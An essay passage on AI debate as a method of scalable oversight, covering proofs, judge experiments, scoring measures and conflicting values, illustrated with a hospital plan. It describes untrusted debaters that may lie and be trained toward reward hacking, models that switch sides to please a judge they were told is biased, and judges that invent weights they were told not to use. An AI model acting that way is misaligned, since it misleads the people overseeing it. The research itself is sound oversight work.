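Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better while human judgement stays a black box, even if an honest Bob and the judge work as one, see the whole tree of sub-claims, and can question Alice as much as they like. The only limit on Bob and the judge is the number m of final sub-claims that they can put to human judgement.

Some sub-claims will get less attention than others. However the checkers choose their m questions, some set of human answers would reverse the overall verdict with at most an m/ρ^d chance that they notice. To be right at least 90% of the time, they must ask at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions. With three splits (d = 3), that is 7 questions when ρ is 2 and 1,383 when ρ is 12.

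The count includes questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where Bob redoes all of Alice's work. Recursion was meant to spare both Bob and the judge from going through everything, but it can do so only when sensitivity is low.

The proof depends on the black box because one human answer must be reversible without affecting any other. Real judgements are more connected than that. A board member who finds one ward understaffed will probably say the same about another ward with the same rota, so asking about the second ward might expose a false answer about the first.

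Chen and colleagues show that if all the answers are connected by a polynomial of limited degree, a checker facing a single untrusted AI needs to ask only one question. Two different polynomials of this kind disagree at almost every point, so a lie about one answer will almost always show up at a randomly chosen point. However, that point usually doesn't correspond to any real question. A computer can extend a database to such points, but a person can't judge whether the answer to a meaningless question is yes.

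Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could fully open the black box of human judgement by reading the code behind it. They hope that a weaker relaxation of the black-box assumption might be enough, or that Bob could make use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* tries the second approach. When Alice splits a problem, Bob may ask her to solve a related sub-problem in which he has secretly planted the answer. If she can't, she probably can't solve her own sub-problems either, so her confident answers to them are weak evidence. The approach works in some examples and fails in others.

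### When one failure is decisive

Li and colleagues consider the limit on sensitivity natural. They say people should be "very suspicious of any argument that is highly sensitive" to single pieces of evidence when each step relies on fuzzy human judgement. A simple calculation supports this. If a board has a 95% chance of judging each of twelve requirements correctly, and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of judging all twelve correctly. King and colleagues similarly estimate an agent's chance of success by multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim.

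But safety requirements are often sensitive because of the task, not because of a weak argument. A hospital plan with a dangerous dosing procedure is unacceptable even if the other eleven chapters are excellent. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted laws in which a few phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice. Such a law is safe to pass only if every phrase is harmless, so an argument that most of its phrases are harmless would be stable but useless. If a limit on sensitivity excludes the honest argument that every phrase is harmless, Alice has a reason to redescribe the question so that showing most phrases are harmless is enough.

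Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important problems fall into two classes. Mathematical claims need proofs in which every step is right, but a computer can check them. Scientific claims rest on noisy evidence, but many independent findings can make them stable. The hospital's bed total fits the first class and a forecast of winter admissions might fit the second. Patient safety and legality fit neither, because they depend on human judgement and a single failure is decisive.

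Redundancy helps with part of this. Suppose the board asks five people about each requirement and takes the majority answer. If each person is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of twelve correct answers rises from 54% to almost 99%. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of repetition to make tasks robust. But five people with similar training may all miss the same subtle fault, and repetition doesn't make the verdict less sensitive to deliberate deception. Even with 101 people per requirement, 51 wrong answers about one requirement, or 4% of all the answers, would overturn the verdict.

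A better approach is to keep the requirements that must all hold at the top level, where there are few of them, and to look for stable arguments at the levels below. Designers could set a separate limit on sensitivity for each split. If the plan has to meet all twelve requirements but the evidence for each has a sensitivity of 2 at both lower levels, the product is 12 × 2 × 2 = 48. About 143 debates would then give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim, compared with about 5,180 if every part at every level had to be right.

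Slack in the plan itself also lowers sensitivity. If the hospital has four separate arrangements for a winter surge and any two would be enough, that requirement's sensitivity is only 4/3. The suspicion that Li and colleagues recommend may therefore be most useful to planners, who can often add a margin where a single failure would otherwise cause the plan to fail.

### Measuring real decompositions

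How far these theorems apply depends on how sensitive honest decompositions of real tasks are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say researchers need a better understanding of when stability is achievable, and Chen and colleagues ask which realistic tasks are robust. Collecting decompositions need not be expensive. King and colleagues' best setup, which both split the claim and estimated confidence, cost 4 to 7 cents per agent run. But their method allows only sub-claims that must all hold, so the sensitivity always equals the number of final sub-claims. A useful study would let models choose other ways to combine evidence and have experts check that the chosen rule correctly describes the task.

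Researchers could then plant faults in realistic plans, including conflicts that no single chapter reveals, and count how often a fault makes at least one sub-claim in the decomposition false. No bound on ρ can make up for a low score on this test, because the proof doesn't cover faults that leave every sub-claim true.

They would also have to find out whether people can recognise independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if they are independent. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. Debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case. It may also be unclear in arguments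 about whether a hospital plan is sensible.

If the sensitivity stays near 2 or 3 as larger tasks add sub-claims, recursive debate can handle cases far too long to write out. If the sensitivity rises with the number of sub-claims, debaters might as well write out every sub-claim, and the number they can write out would limit what debate can supervise.

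## Do judges decide better after a debate?

The theorems about splitting a claim assume that the judge rules correctly on the one small piece left at the end. Experiments test whether real judges rule more accurately after hearing two sides. Usually, a judge answers questions with and without a debate, and researchers who know the answers count the mistakes. The debaters in most of these tests only follow instructions to argue well, so the tests leave out the reward hacking that comes with training debaters to win.

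### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Julian Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the set-up, which Arnesen and colleagues later used for training. The debaters quote from a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read, and the judge knows that the quotations are genuine. If a debate brings this judge up to the level of someone who has read the story, it might also help experts judge better than they could alone. Researchers call this approach sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between those of a weaker and a stronger group of people.

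Parrish and colleagues tested debate in 2022 with human debaters and judges, first with one turn per debater and then with two. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version made the judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used stronger debaters, hiring about half of New York University's debate team. Their judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and the judges' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the students.

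By early 2024, Khan and colleagues had prompted language models to debate well enough that debate again helped judges decide more accurately, whether the judges were people or weaker models. Judges found the truth more often as debaters got better at winning, but less often as consultants did. Michael cautions that the AI judge believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made it very easy to exploit.

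### Missing facts and missing ability

In the story experiments, the judge lacks facts but could use them if it had them. One genuine quotation can settle who stole a letter, and the judge can recognize that. Each debater has a reason to find the best passage for its side, so the judge gets well-chosen passages from a text it can't read. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than checking it better.

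The health board has the whole hospital plan, but nobody has time to read it all, so the board is still somewhat like the judge who hasn't read the story. A critic who quotes three bed figures from three chapters is doing what the debaters did with the story. The early results are encouraging for faults that such quotations can expose. They are much less informative about faults that are hard to judge even with the right pages open, such as an optimistic estimate of winter illness. A quotation proves that the estimate is in the plan but not that it's wrong.

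In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in both situations, using 128 questions from each of nine question sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. Five had no article and covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, and the last included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters over three rounds, and four models of different strength judged.

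When the article was hidden from them, judges did better after a debate than after consultancy or without help. The exception was the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better after a debate than alone. Every judge did better still when it read the article. For a board with enough time, the equivalent would be to read the plan.

Without a hidden article, debate still beat consultancy, but it often failed to beat a judge working alone.

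| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, no hidden article |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues think the middle two rows are the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and the debaters were no stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the questions with images, the results for debate and for the judge alone were again too close to tell apart.

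Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did showing the judge worked examples. Asking the judge to reason step by step either changed nothing or made it less accurate. The researchers suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train and select them to answer questions directly. Practice at judging might improve the results, but they didn't test this.

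### The dispute over scoring

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it chose as correct and the other has to argue against it. The judge rejected many more of the wrong choices after a debate than after a consultancy, but also somewhat more of the right ones. On questions that came without an article or images, Gemini had chosen correctly 84% of the time, so a small drop in the judge's accuracy on those choices could cancel a large gain on the other 16%.

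This can mislead, as in a made-up example where 84 of 100 answers are right. After a consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. After a debate, it accepts 90% and 50%. The judge is correct 84.6% of the time after consultancy and 83.6% after debate, so debate looks slightly worse. Yet debate gives the model a stronger incentive to be right, because being right raises its chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points, compared with 25 under consultancy.

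Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They give the extreme case of a judge who believes whatever the AI says. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right just as often while providing no oversight.

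Like Kenton and colleagues, they consider the usual consultancy baseline too weak, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer in half the cases. They accept that beating it has some value, but doing so can't show which of several protocols is best.

Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

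Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI argues for that one. They come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The judge who believes everything assigns 1 in both conversations and so scores zero. Treating the acceptance rates in the made-up example as probabilities gives consultancy a score of 0.31 and debate 0.59, which reverses their ranking.

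When two identical models debate and speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever model is being tested. So p(false) is 1 − p(true), and the new score effectively measures the judge's accuracy. Earlier accuracy figures for this kind of debate are therefore still useful, but they can't safely be compared with the figures for consultancy. A judge with no help becomes a fair baseline even when there is a hidden text. Under that baseline, an AI does best by agreeing with what the judge already believes.

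Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as judge and stronger models as debaters and consultants, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than the judge alone, and a single argument that the judge couldn't question scored no better than the judge alone. The researchers infer that questioning a consultant gives it more chances to persuade the judge.

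The test was small, and the models told to argue for a false answer may be worse at lying than a model that has learned to lie. The score also requires a known right answer, but it could still be useful for complex plans if researchers wrote the plans themselves and planted the faults.

### When a critic helps

The May 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues avoided the weak baseline. Their consultant defended its own solution, and their critic was free to agree with that solution. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

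They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For the right answers, precision P is the share of the judge's approvals that were correct, and recall R is the share of right answers that the judge approved. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). They calculated the same score for the judge's rejections of wrong answers and averaged the two. Like the coefficient in DeepMind's training runs, macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge who approves everything. If 70 of 100 answers are right, that judge scores only 0.41.

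The table shows the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, when the judge hears a debate instead of a consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the answer for itself.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change with debate | Judge checked the answer (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
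| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the judge approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. The critic gave the judge something to test, such as an input that makes the program fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarized the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The first Qwen gain depends partly on the prompt's wording, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Adding a second consultant on the programming problems, to match the computation a critic uses, didn't close the gap.

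Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs provide limited evidence. Both puzzle pairs gained, but the puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the programming problems, so the critic's advantage is hard to separate from other differences in ability.

In the pairs that gained, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. The judge had adopted the critic's opinion, which is fine if the critic is sincere. These critics had little reason to mislead, because they were free to agree and weren't trained to win. If a developer could always count on such a critic, it could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict. Debate needs a judge when the critic would say anything to win, and this experiment didn't test that case.

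The judges mostly erred on the puzzles by accepting the proposer's way of looking at the puzzle, and on code by taking shortcuts. Accepting the proposer's view could be a serious problem for a hospital plan with a misleading framework, such as the one in the chapter that measures access by distance alone.

### People and AI models as judges

Most of these judges were AI models, but the judge of a hospital plan may be a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested both human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides, in turns of up to 100 words. They collected 507 judgments from people recruited online. About half the participants started with a false general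 belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

| Judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as were Gemma's loss and Claude's loss under consultancy. Claude's loss under debate was just short of significance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

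The human result is weaker than it looks. People in the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them doubt their false beliefs and guess instead would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The groups were also small (92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, inferred from the percentages), so the nine-point difference between them afterwards could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from pooling that debate group with a second one, whose members each judged a debate before discussing it. The two groups together were right 61.3% of the time.

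The contrast with AI judges may be largely due to what the judges already knew. The facts were probably in the models' training data, which would explain why most models were right more than 80% of the time before the debate and had little room to improve. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change a settled belief. When they instructed models to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before a debate to 8.1% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the models both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so a model that didn't change its mind may just have been following the first instruction.

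A board has several members, so the experiments with groups are relevant too. When the researchers combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing a debate for up to ten minutes did not improve people's accuracy beyond what they had gained from reading it. Individual judgments were also more reliable when people were confident. In the pooled data, judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A developer could train on the confident verdicts and discard the rest, but a cut-off of 85 left only about 28% of the judgments. If people are least sure about the most complicated plans, the developer would be discarding the judgments on those plans.

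Panels of AI judges did worse than human groups when they were made up of copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so the benefit may not come from mixing models alone.

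### Judging research proposals

All the questions so far have a right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests AI models as judges of work that has no right answer, by comparing their preferences among AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. It included no debates, so it shows only how good a judge would be before a debate starts.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Scores from researchers outside that person's discussion pair agreed with the preference 77% of the time.

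The 77% figure comes from an unusually clear set of cases. Across all the judgments, agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 49% after them, about what chance would give. Agreement rose only among the strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. So the discussions seem to have made people's confidence more informative without increasing overall agreement.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, and the other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Baig and colleagues report 69% agreement for Fable 5. Its overall score implies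 that it matched the researchers on only about four of the other 18.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for the proposals on five questions, and a health board would hope to have more time.

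Newer models haven't closed the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, a weekly roundup of AI news from November 2026, reports that once the test no longer allows a certain shortcut, scores fall over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and end up below chance. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy. A judge guessing at random would score about 50%, so a score reliably below that would mean that the model's standards run against the researchers'. Training on its verdicts would then favour proposals that the researchers like less.

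On research proposals, the critics would come from the same models that score near chance, so they may lack the advantage over the judge that Elasky and colleagues found necessary. A critic with poor overall taste might still notice that an experiment has no control group, and a judge could check that. No one has tested whether such objections would bring an AI judge's decisions closer to the researchers' own.

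### Varying the number of requirements

None of these experiments varied the number of requirements an answer had to meet or how they interacted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* calls its task "structurally simple" because the difficulty lay in specialist facts rather than long reasoning. Elasky and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future research. The proposals in TASTE had to meet several requirements, but the benchmark uses one overall score, so it can't show which requirements a judge missed.

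An experiment that varied the number of requirements could use hospital plans written for it, with 2, 4, 8 or 12 requirements each. The plans would all be the same length, so that those with more requirements didn't also take longer to read. Half would be sound, and each of the others would contain one conflict between two chapters that are fine on their own, such as two departments relying on the same ten nurses at the same hour. With one chapter per requirement, there would be one pair of chapters to check in a plan with two requirements and 66 in a plan with twelve.

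The faults must be equally hard to recognise in plans of every size. To check this, the researchers could first show judges only the two conflicting passages, side by side, and ask whether both can hold. If judges are right about 95% of the time at every size, any fall in accuracy on the full plans comes from difficulty finding the conflict or from distraction by other objections.

Each plan would go to a judge working alone, a judge with an open consultant, a judge with one written critique, and a judge with a full debate. In a fifth condition, the critic would know where the fault was. If judges did well only in the fifth condition, the critics' weakness would be finding faults, and better critics might fix it. If judges did badly there too, even critics who knew the fault would be failing to convince the judge, as seemed to happen when DeepMind trained a critic against its weak maths judge.

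The researchers would record how often judges accept sound plans and how often they accept faulty ones. A critic that objects to everything would lower both rates, while a useful critic would lower only the rate for faulty plans. The researchers would then put both rates into the formula of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues to calculate how much a proposer gains by writing a sound plan.

If debate scales by splitting tasks up, its advantage over a judge alone should grow between 2 and 12 requirements, because the judge would have to search more pairs of requirements for conflicts, while in a debate the critic does this. If debate fails on complex tasks, the critic should also miss more conflicts as requirements are added, and the advantage should shrink. A large advantage that stayed the same at every size would suggest that the critic helps for reasons unrelated to the number of requirements.

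A second series would keep every plan at twelve requirements and vary only the number of chapters involved in a single fault, with conflicts planted among two, three, four or five chapters. Halford's participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions, so human judges might cope with the first series and fail the second. A third series could use a doubtful estimate on which several chapters rely. Comparing two passages would not settle such a case, so the researchers would have to rely on a panel of experts for the right answer, with the disagreements that Baig and colleagues found.

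Critics will also find faults that nobody planted. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another programming benchmark, the transcripts revealed mismatches between its task descriptions and its tests. The researchers would therefore have to review objections to the "sound" plans and correct the answer key before scoring. They would also need a stated rule for when a plan passes, because planting flaws doesn't supply an answer when values conflict.

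About 330 judgments for each condition at each plan size would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The first series has four sizes and five conditions, so it needs about 6,600 judgments, which is cheap with AI judges. People could judge just the smallest and largest plans, with and without a critique. That would take about 1,320 judgments, two and a half times as many as the October study collected.

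## Can one verdict stand for values that conflict?

Facts alone can't settle whether a health board should keep a small town's emergency department open or close it to shorten the queue for hip operations. Unless the board has already decided how to weigh one against the other, a judge who picks the winner of a debate between the two plans has to make that decision.

Most debate theory doesn't cover this case. Lechner and colleagues describe the usual assumption that people's true preferences are already encoded in a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if debaters who play well give the correct answer to almost every question. Both the assumption and this definition of success require a correct answer to exist before the debate starts. The maths problems on which Kenton and colleagues trained their model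 had correct answers, but the board's choice may not have one.

### One rubric, two winners

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and says that walking is free. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric lists four criteria for grading the answers, and each answer meets two.

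| Criterion | Answer that meets it | Weights that favour detail | Weights that favour brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Picks one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Answer A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the weights that favour detail, and B wins by the same margin under the weights that favour brevity. The rubric allows both sets of weights, so it doesn't determine a winner, even though nobody disputes the facts about the answers.

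Pan and colleagues turn this into a test. For each criterion k, let x(k) be 1 if A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are equal, and let w(k) be the weight of the criterion. The weights add up to 1, and A's lead is

lead = Σ w(k) × x(k).

The test computes the smallest and largest lead A can have over B under the allowed weights. A wins if the smallest lead is above zero, and B wins if the largest is below zero. In the travel example, the lead ranges from −0.40 to 0.40, so neither wins.

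Suppose the two versions of the hospital plan are equal on ten requirements, but keeping the emergency department is better for access and closing it is better for waiting times. The version that keeps it then leads by the weight of access minus the weight of waiting times. If the board allows weights of 0.10 to 0.15 for access and 0.05 to 0.12 for waiting times, that lead ranges from −0.02 to 0.10. Either version could be ahead, so there is no winner. If the board lowers the upper limit for waiting times to 0.09, the lead ranges from 0.01 to 0.10, and the emergency department stays open.

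A board unwilling to set weights could accept a version only if it was better on at least one requirement and worse on none. Economists call this the Pareto rule. Pan and colleagues applied it to 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated two AI systems on four criteria. It produced a winner in 78% of them, probably because people who like one system tend to rate it higher on everything. The twelve requirements of a hospital plan conflict much more. If each requirement were equally likely to favour either version, independently of the others, the rule would produce a winner in only one comparison in 2,048.

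A weighted formula also lets a gain on any requirement make up for a loss on any other. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes, strict priorities and interactions need separate rules. A board that would reject any plan with a dangerous dosing procedure needs a veto, because no weight below 1 on dosing safety would guarantee rejection.

### Judges who fill in the missing rule

Pan and colleagues tested whether AI judges notice when a rubric doesn't determine which answer is better. They generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions, and a program checked every answer against five pass-or-fail criteria. In 1,345 of the pairs, each answer did better than the other on at least one criterion. In the cleanest version of the test, the judges saw only which answer did better on each criterion. The researchers told them to call every conflict undetermined, and not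 to invent weights or pick the answer that won more criteria.

Six freely downloadable models, run without step-by-step reasoning, made no mistakes on pairs that had a clear winner or were exactly equal. On pairs where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, a model chose the same answer both times in 577 cases. That answer was always the one that did better on more criteria, although the instructions had banned choosing a winner that way. Training on such verdicts could reward a hospital plan for meeting seven minor requirements at the expense of five serious ones.

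Reasoning nearly removed the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models that were allowed to reason broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, reading the answers themselves, also never broke it on 200 conflicts, each shown in both orders.

When the instructions said nothing about trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 presentations. In 119 of them, or 29.8% of the 400, it didn't state the assumption that decided the result. It had usually scored the criteria correctly, so the problem was the missing trade-off rule. The two conditions also asked for different kinds of output, which may explain part of the contrast.

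An explicit rule doesn't help if the judge scores the answers differently than people do. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs of chatbot answers on which four people all reported the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Even with the Pareto rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. In all 16, its scores contained no conflict, so it applied the rule correctly to scores that people would dispute. A critic might help, since debaters can present evidence about whether an answer is truthful.

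### The priorities a judge brings

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, measured how much of the disagreement between judges comes from their priorities. They had 21 AI models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better overall, but all 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 who answered consistently found the other more insightful.

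The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons. The fitted weights were nearly the same for different halves of a judge's data but differed considerably between judges. One model gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights describe a judge's choices, not how the model makes them.

Some of the judges' disagreement was about facts rather than priorities, and a debate could help with that part. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

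Giving judges a list of criteria doesn't control how they weigh them. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric with six criteria, then compared their verdicts with those from a formula that set weights for the same criteria. The formula matched the reference verdicts better than the judges' own verdicts did for three judges, and about equally well for the fourth.

A judge's habits can pass into the model it trains. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on medical questions with the same rubrics, changing only the judge. Scores on a medical benchmark ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Switching from the worst judge to the best therefore raised the score about as much as training with the worst judge did. With one judge, 97% of the trained model's answers in a test sample reached a 4,000-character limit,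 up from 4% before training. The judges may also have interpreted the answers differently or made different mistakes, so the spread in scores can't be attributed to their priorities alone.

These three studies measured error rates on short answers, not in debates, so they don't show how often the judge of a hospital plan would invent a rule. But the problem carries over to debate, because critics mostly contribute facts, and facts about two plans don't determine which is better. After hearing both sides, the judge still has to decide how much weight to give each value, and these studies suggest that it will use its own weights, often without saying so. Debaters who train against one judge for thousands of rounds would have a strong incentive to learn those weights and write plans to suit them.

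Debate adds one possible safeguard. A critic could object that a verdict is right only if waiting times matter more than access, and that the board never said they do. The judge could quickly check this against the board's rules. Nobody seems to have tested whether trained critics would raise such objections or whether judges would act on them.

### Arguing about the weights

Defenders of debate reply that the debaters can argue about the weights too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) extends the holiday example by having one debater say that Bali is too hot and the other answer, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The judge can recognise whether this claim about their own preferences is true.

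Debaters could argue about a health board's priorities in a similar way. They could point to the sums the board has paid to shorten ambulance journeys, or to a legal limit on journey times. They could also show that a proposed weight would force the board to close a maternity ward it has promised to keep. Such arguments can settle a case when the board's existing commitments imply an answer.

When the board's commitments don't settle a question, the debaters begin to shape its priorities instead of reporting them, which gives the better persuader an advantage. Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true points to stress, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

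Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions with no agreed answer. They first recorded which side each of four models consistently took. Then they described to each model a judge who would lean the other way, and let the model choose which side to defend. In one case, they told a model that had put duty above revenge that its judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge was supposed to like, but rarely switched without a description of the judge.

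The real judge was a weaker model told to be objective. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, so the quality of the debaters changed few verdicts. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in this, although one side of a question may also be easier to defend.

More encouragingly, the models won more often when they defended the side they had originally taken, which the researchers see as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But another model that compared individual arguments rated those against the debater's original side as clearer and more relevant. The experiment had no human judges, and its debaters were only somewhat more capable than the judge.

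### Judges who start out wrong

Some disputes that look like conflicts of values turn out to rest on facts, and debate has a better record on these. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, and the right answers came from scientific articles. GPT-4o argued either both sides in a debate or one randomly chosen side as a consultant, and judges could ask questions in both formats.

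| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups by about seven points, so the gain wasn't limited to people whose general views matched the science. But its advantage over consultancy among sceptics could be chance, and the comparison was with the weak form of consultancy, in which the AI doesn't choose its side. Among judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident at the start, only a third corrected themselves after a debate, compared with 42% after consultancy, a difference that could also be chance.

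Earlier studies of oversight may also have overstated how well simple methods work. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed work that seemed to show these methods succeeding, and found that the human evaluators probably helped by knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Majority votes don't remove a mistake that most people share. Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule for which human answers he will overrule, covering at most a share ε of all questions. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after his changes.

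Suppose ε is 1% and there are 10,000 questions the board might be asked. Bob may overrule 100 of the answers. If Alice's case that the plan is fair rests on five answers about remote towns, he can defeat it by overruling all five. If it needs a majority of 300 separate answers, and all 300 support her, she still has 200 after he overrules 100. Alice therefore needs an argument with low sensitivity, as she does in the recursive protocols.

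Bob's rule could be far too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each question separately. The judge can then test Cliff on random questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

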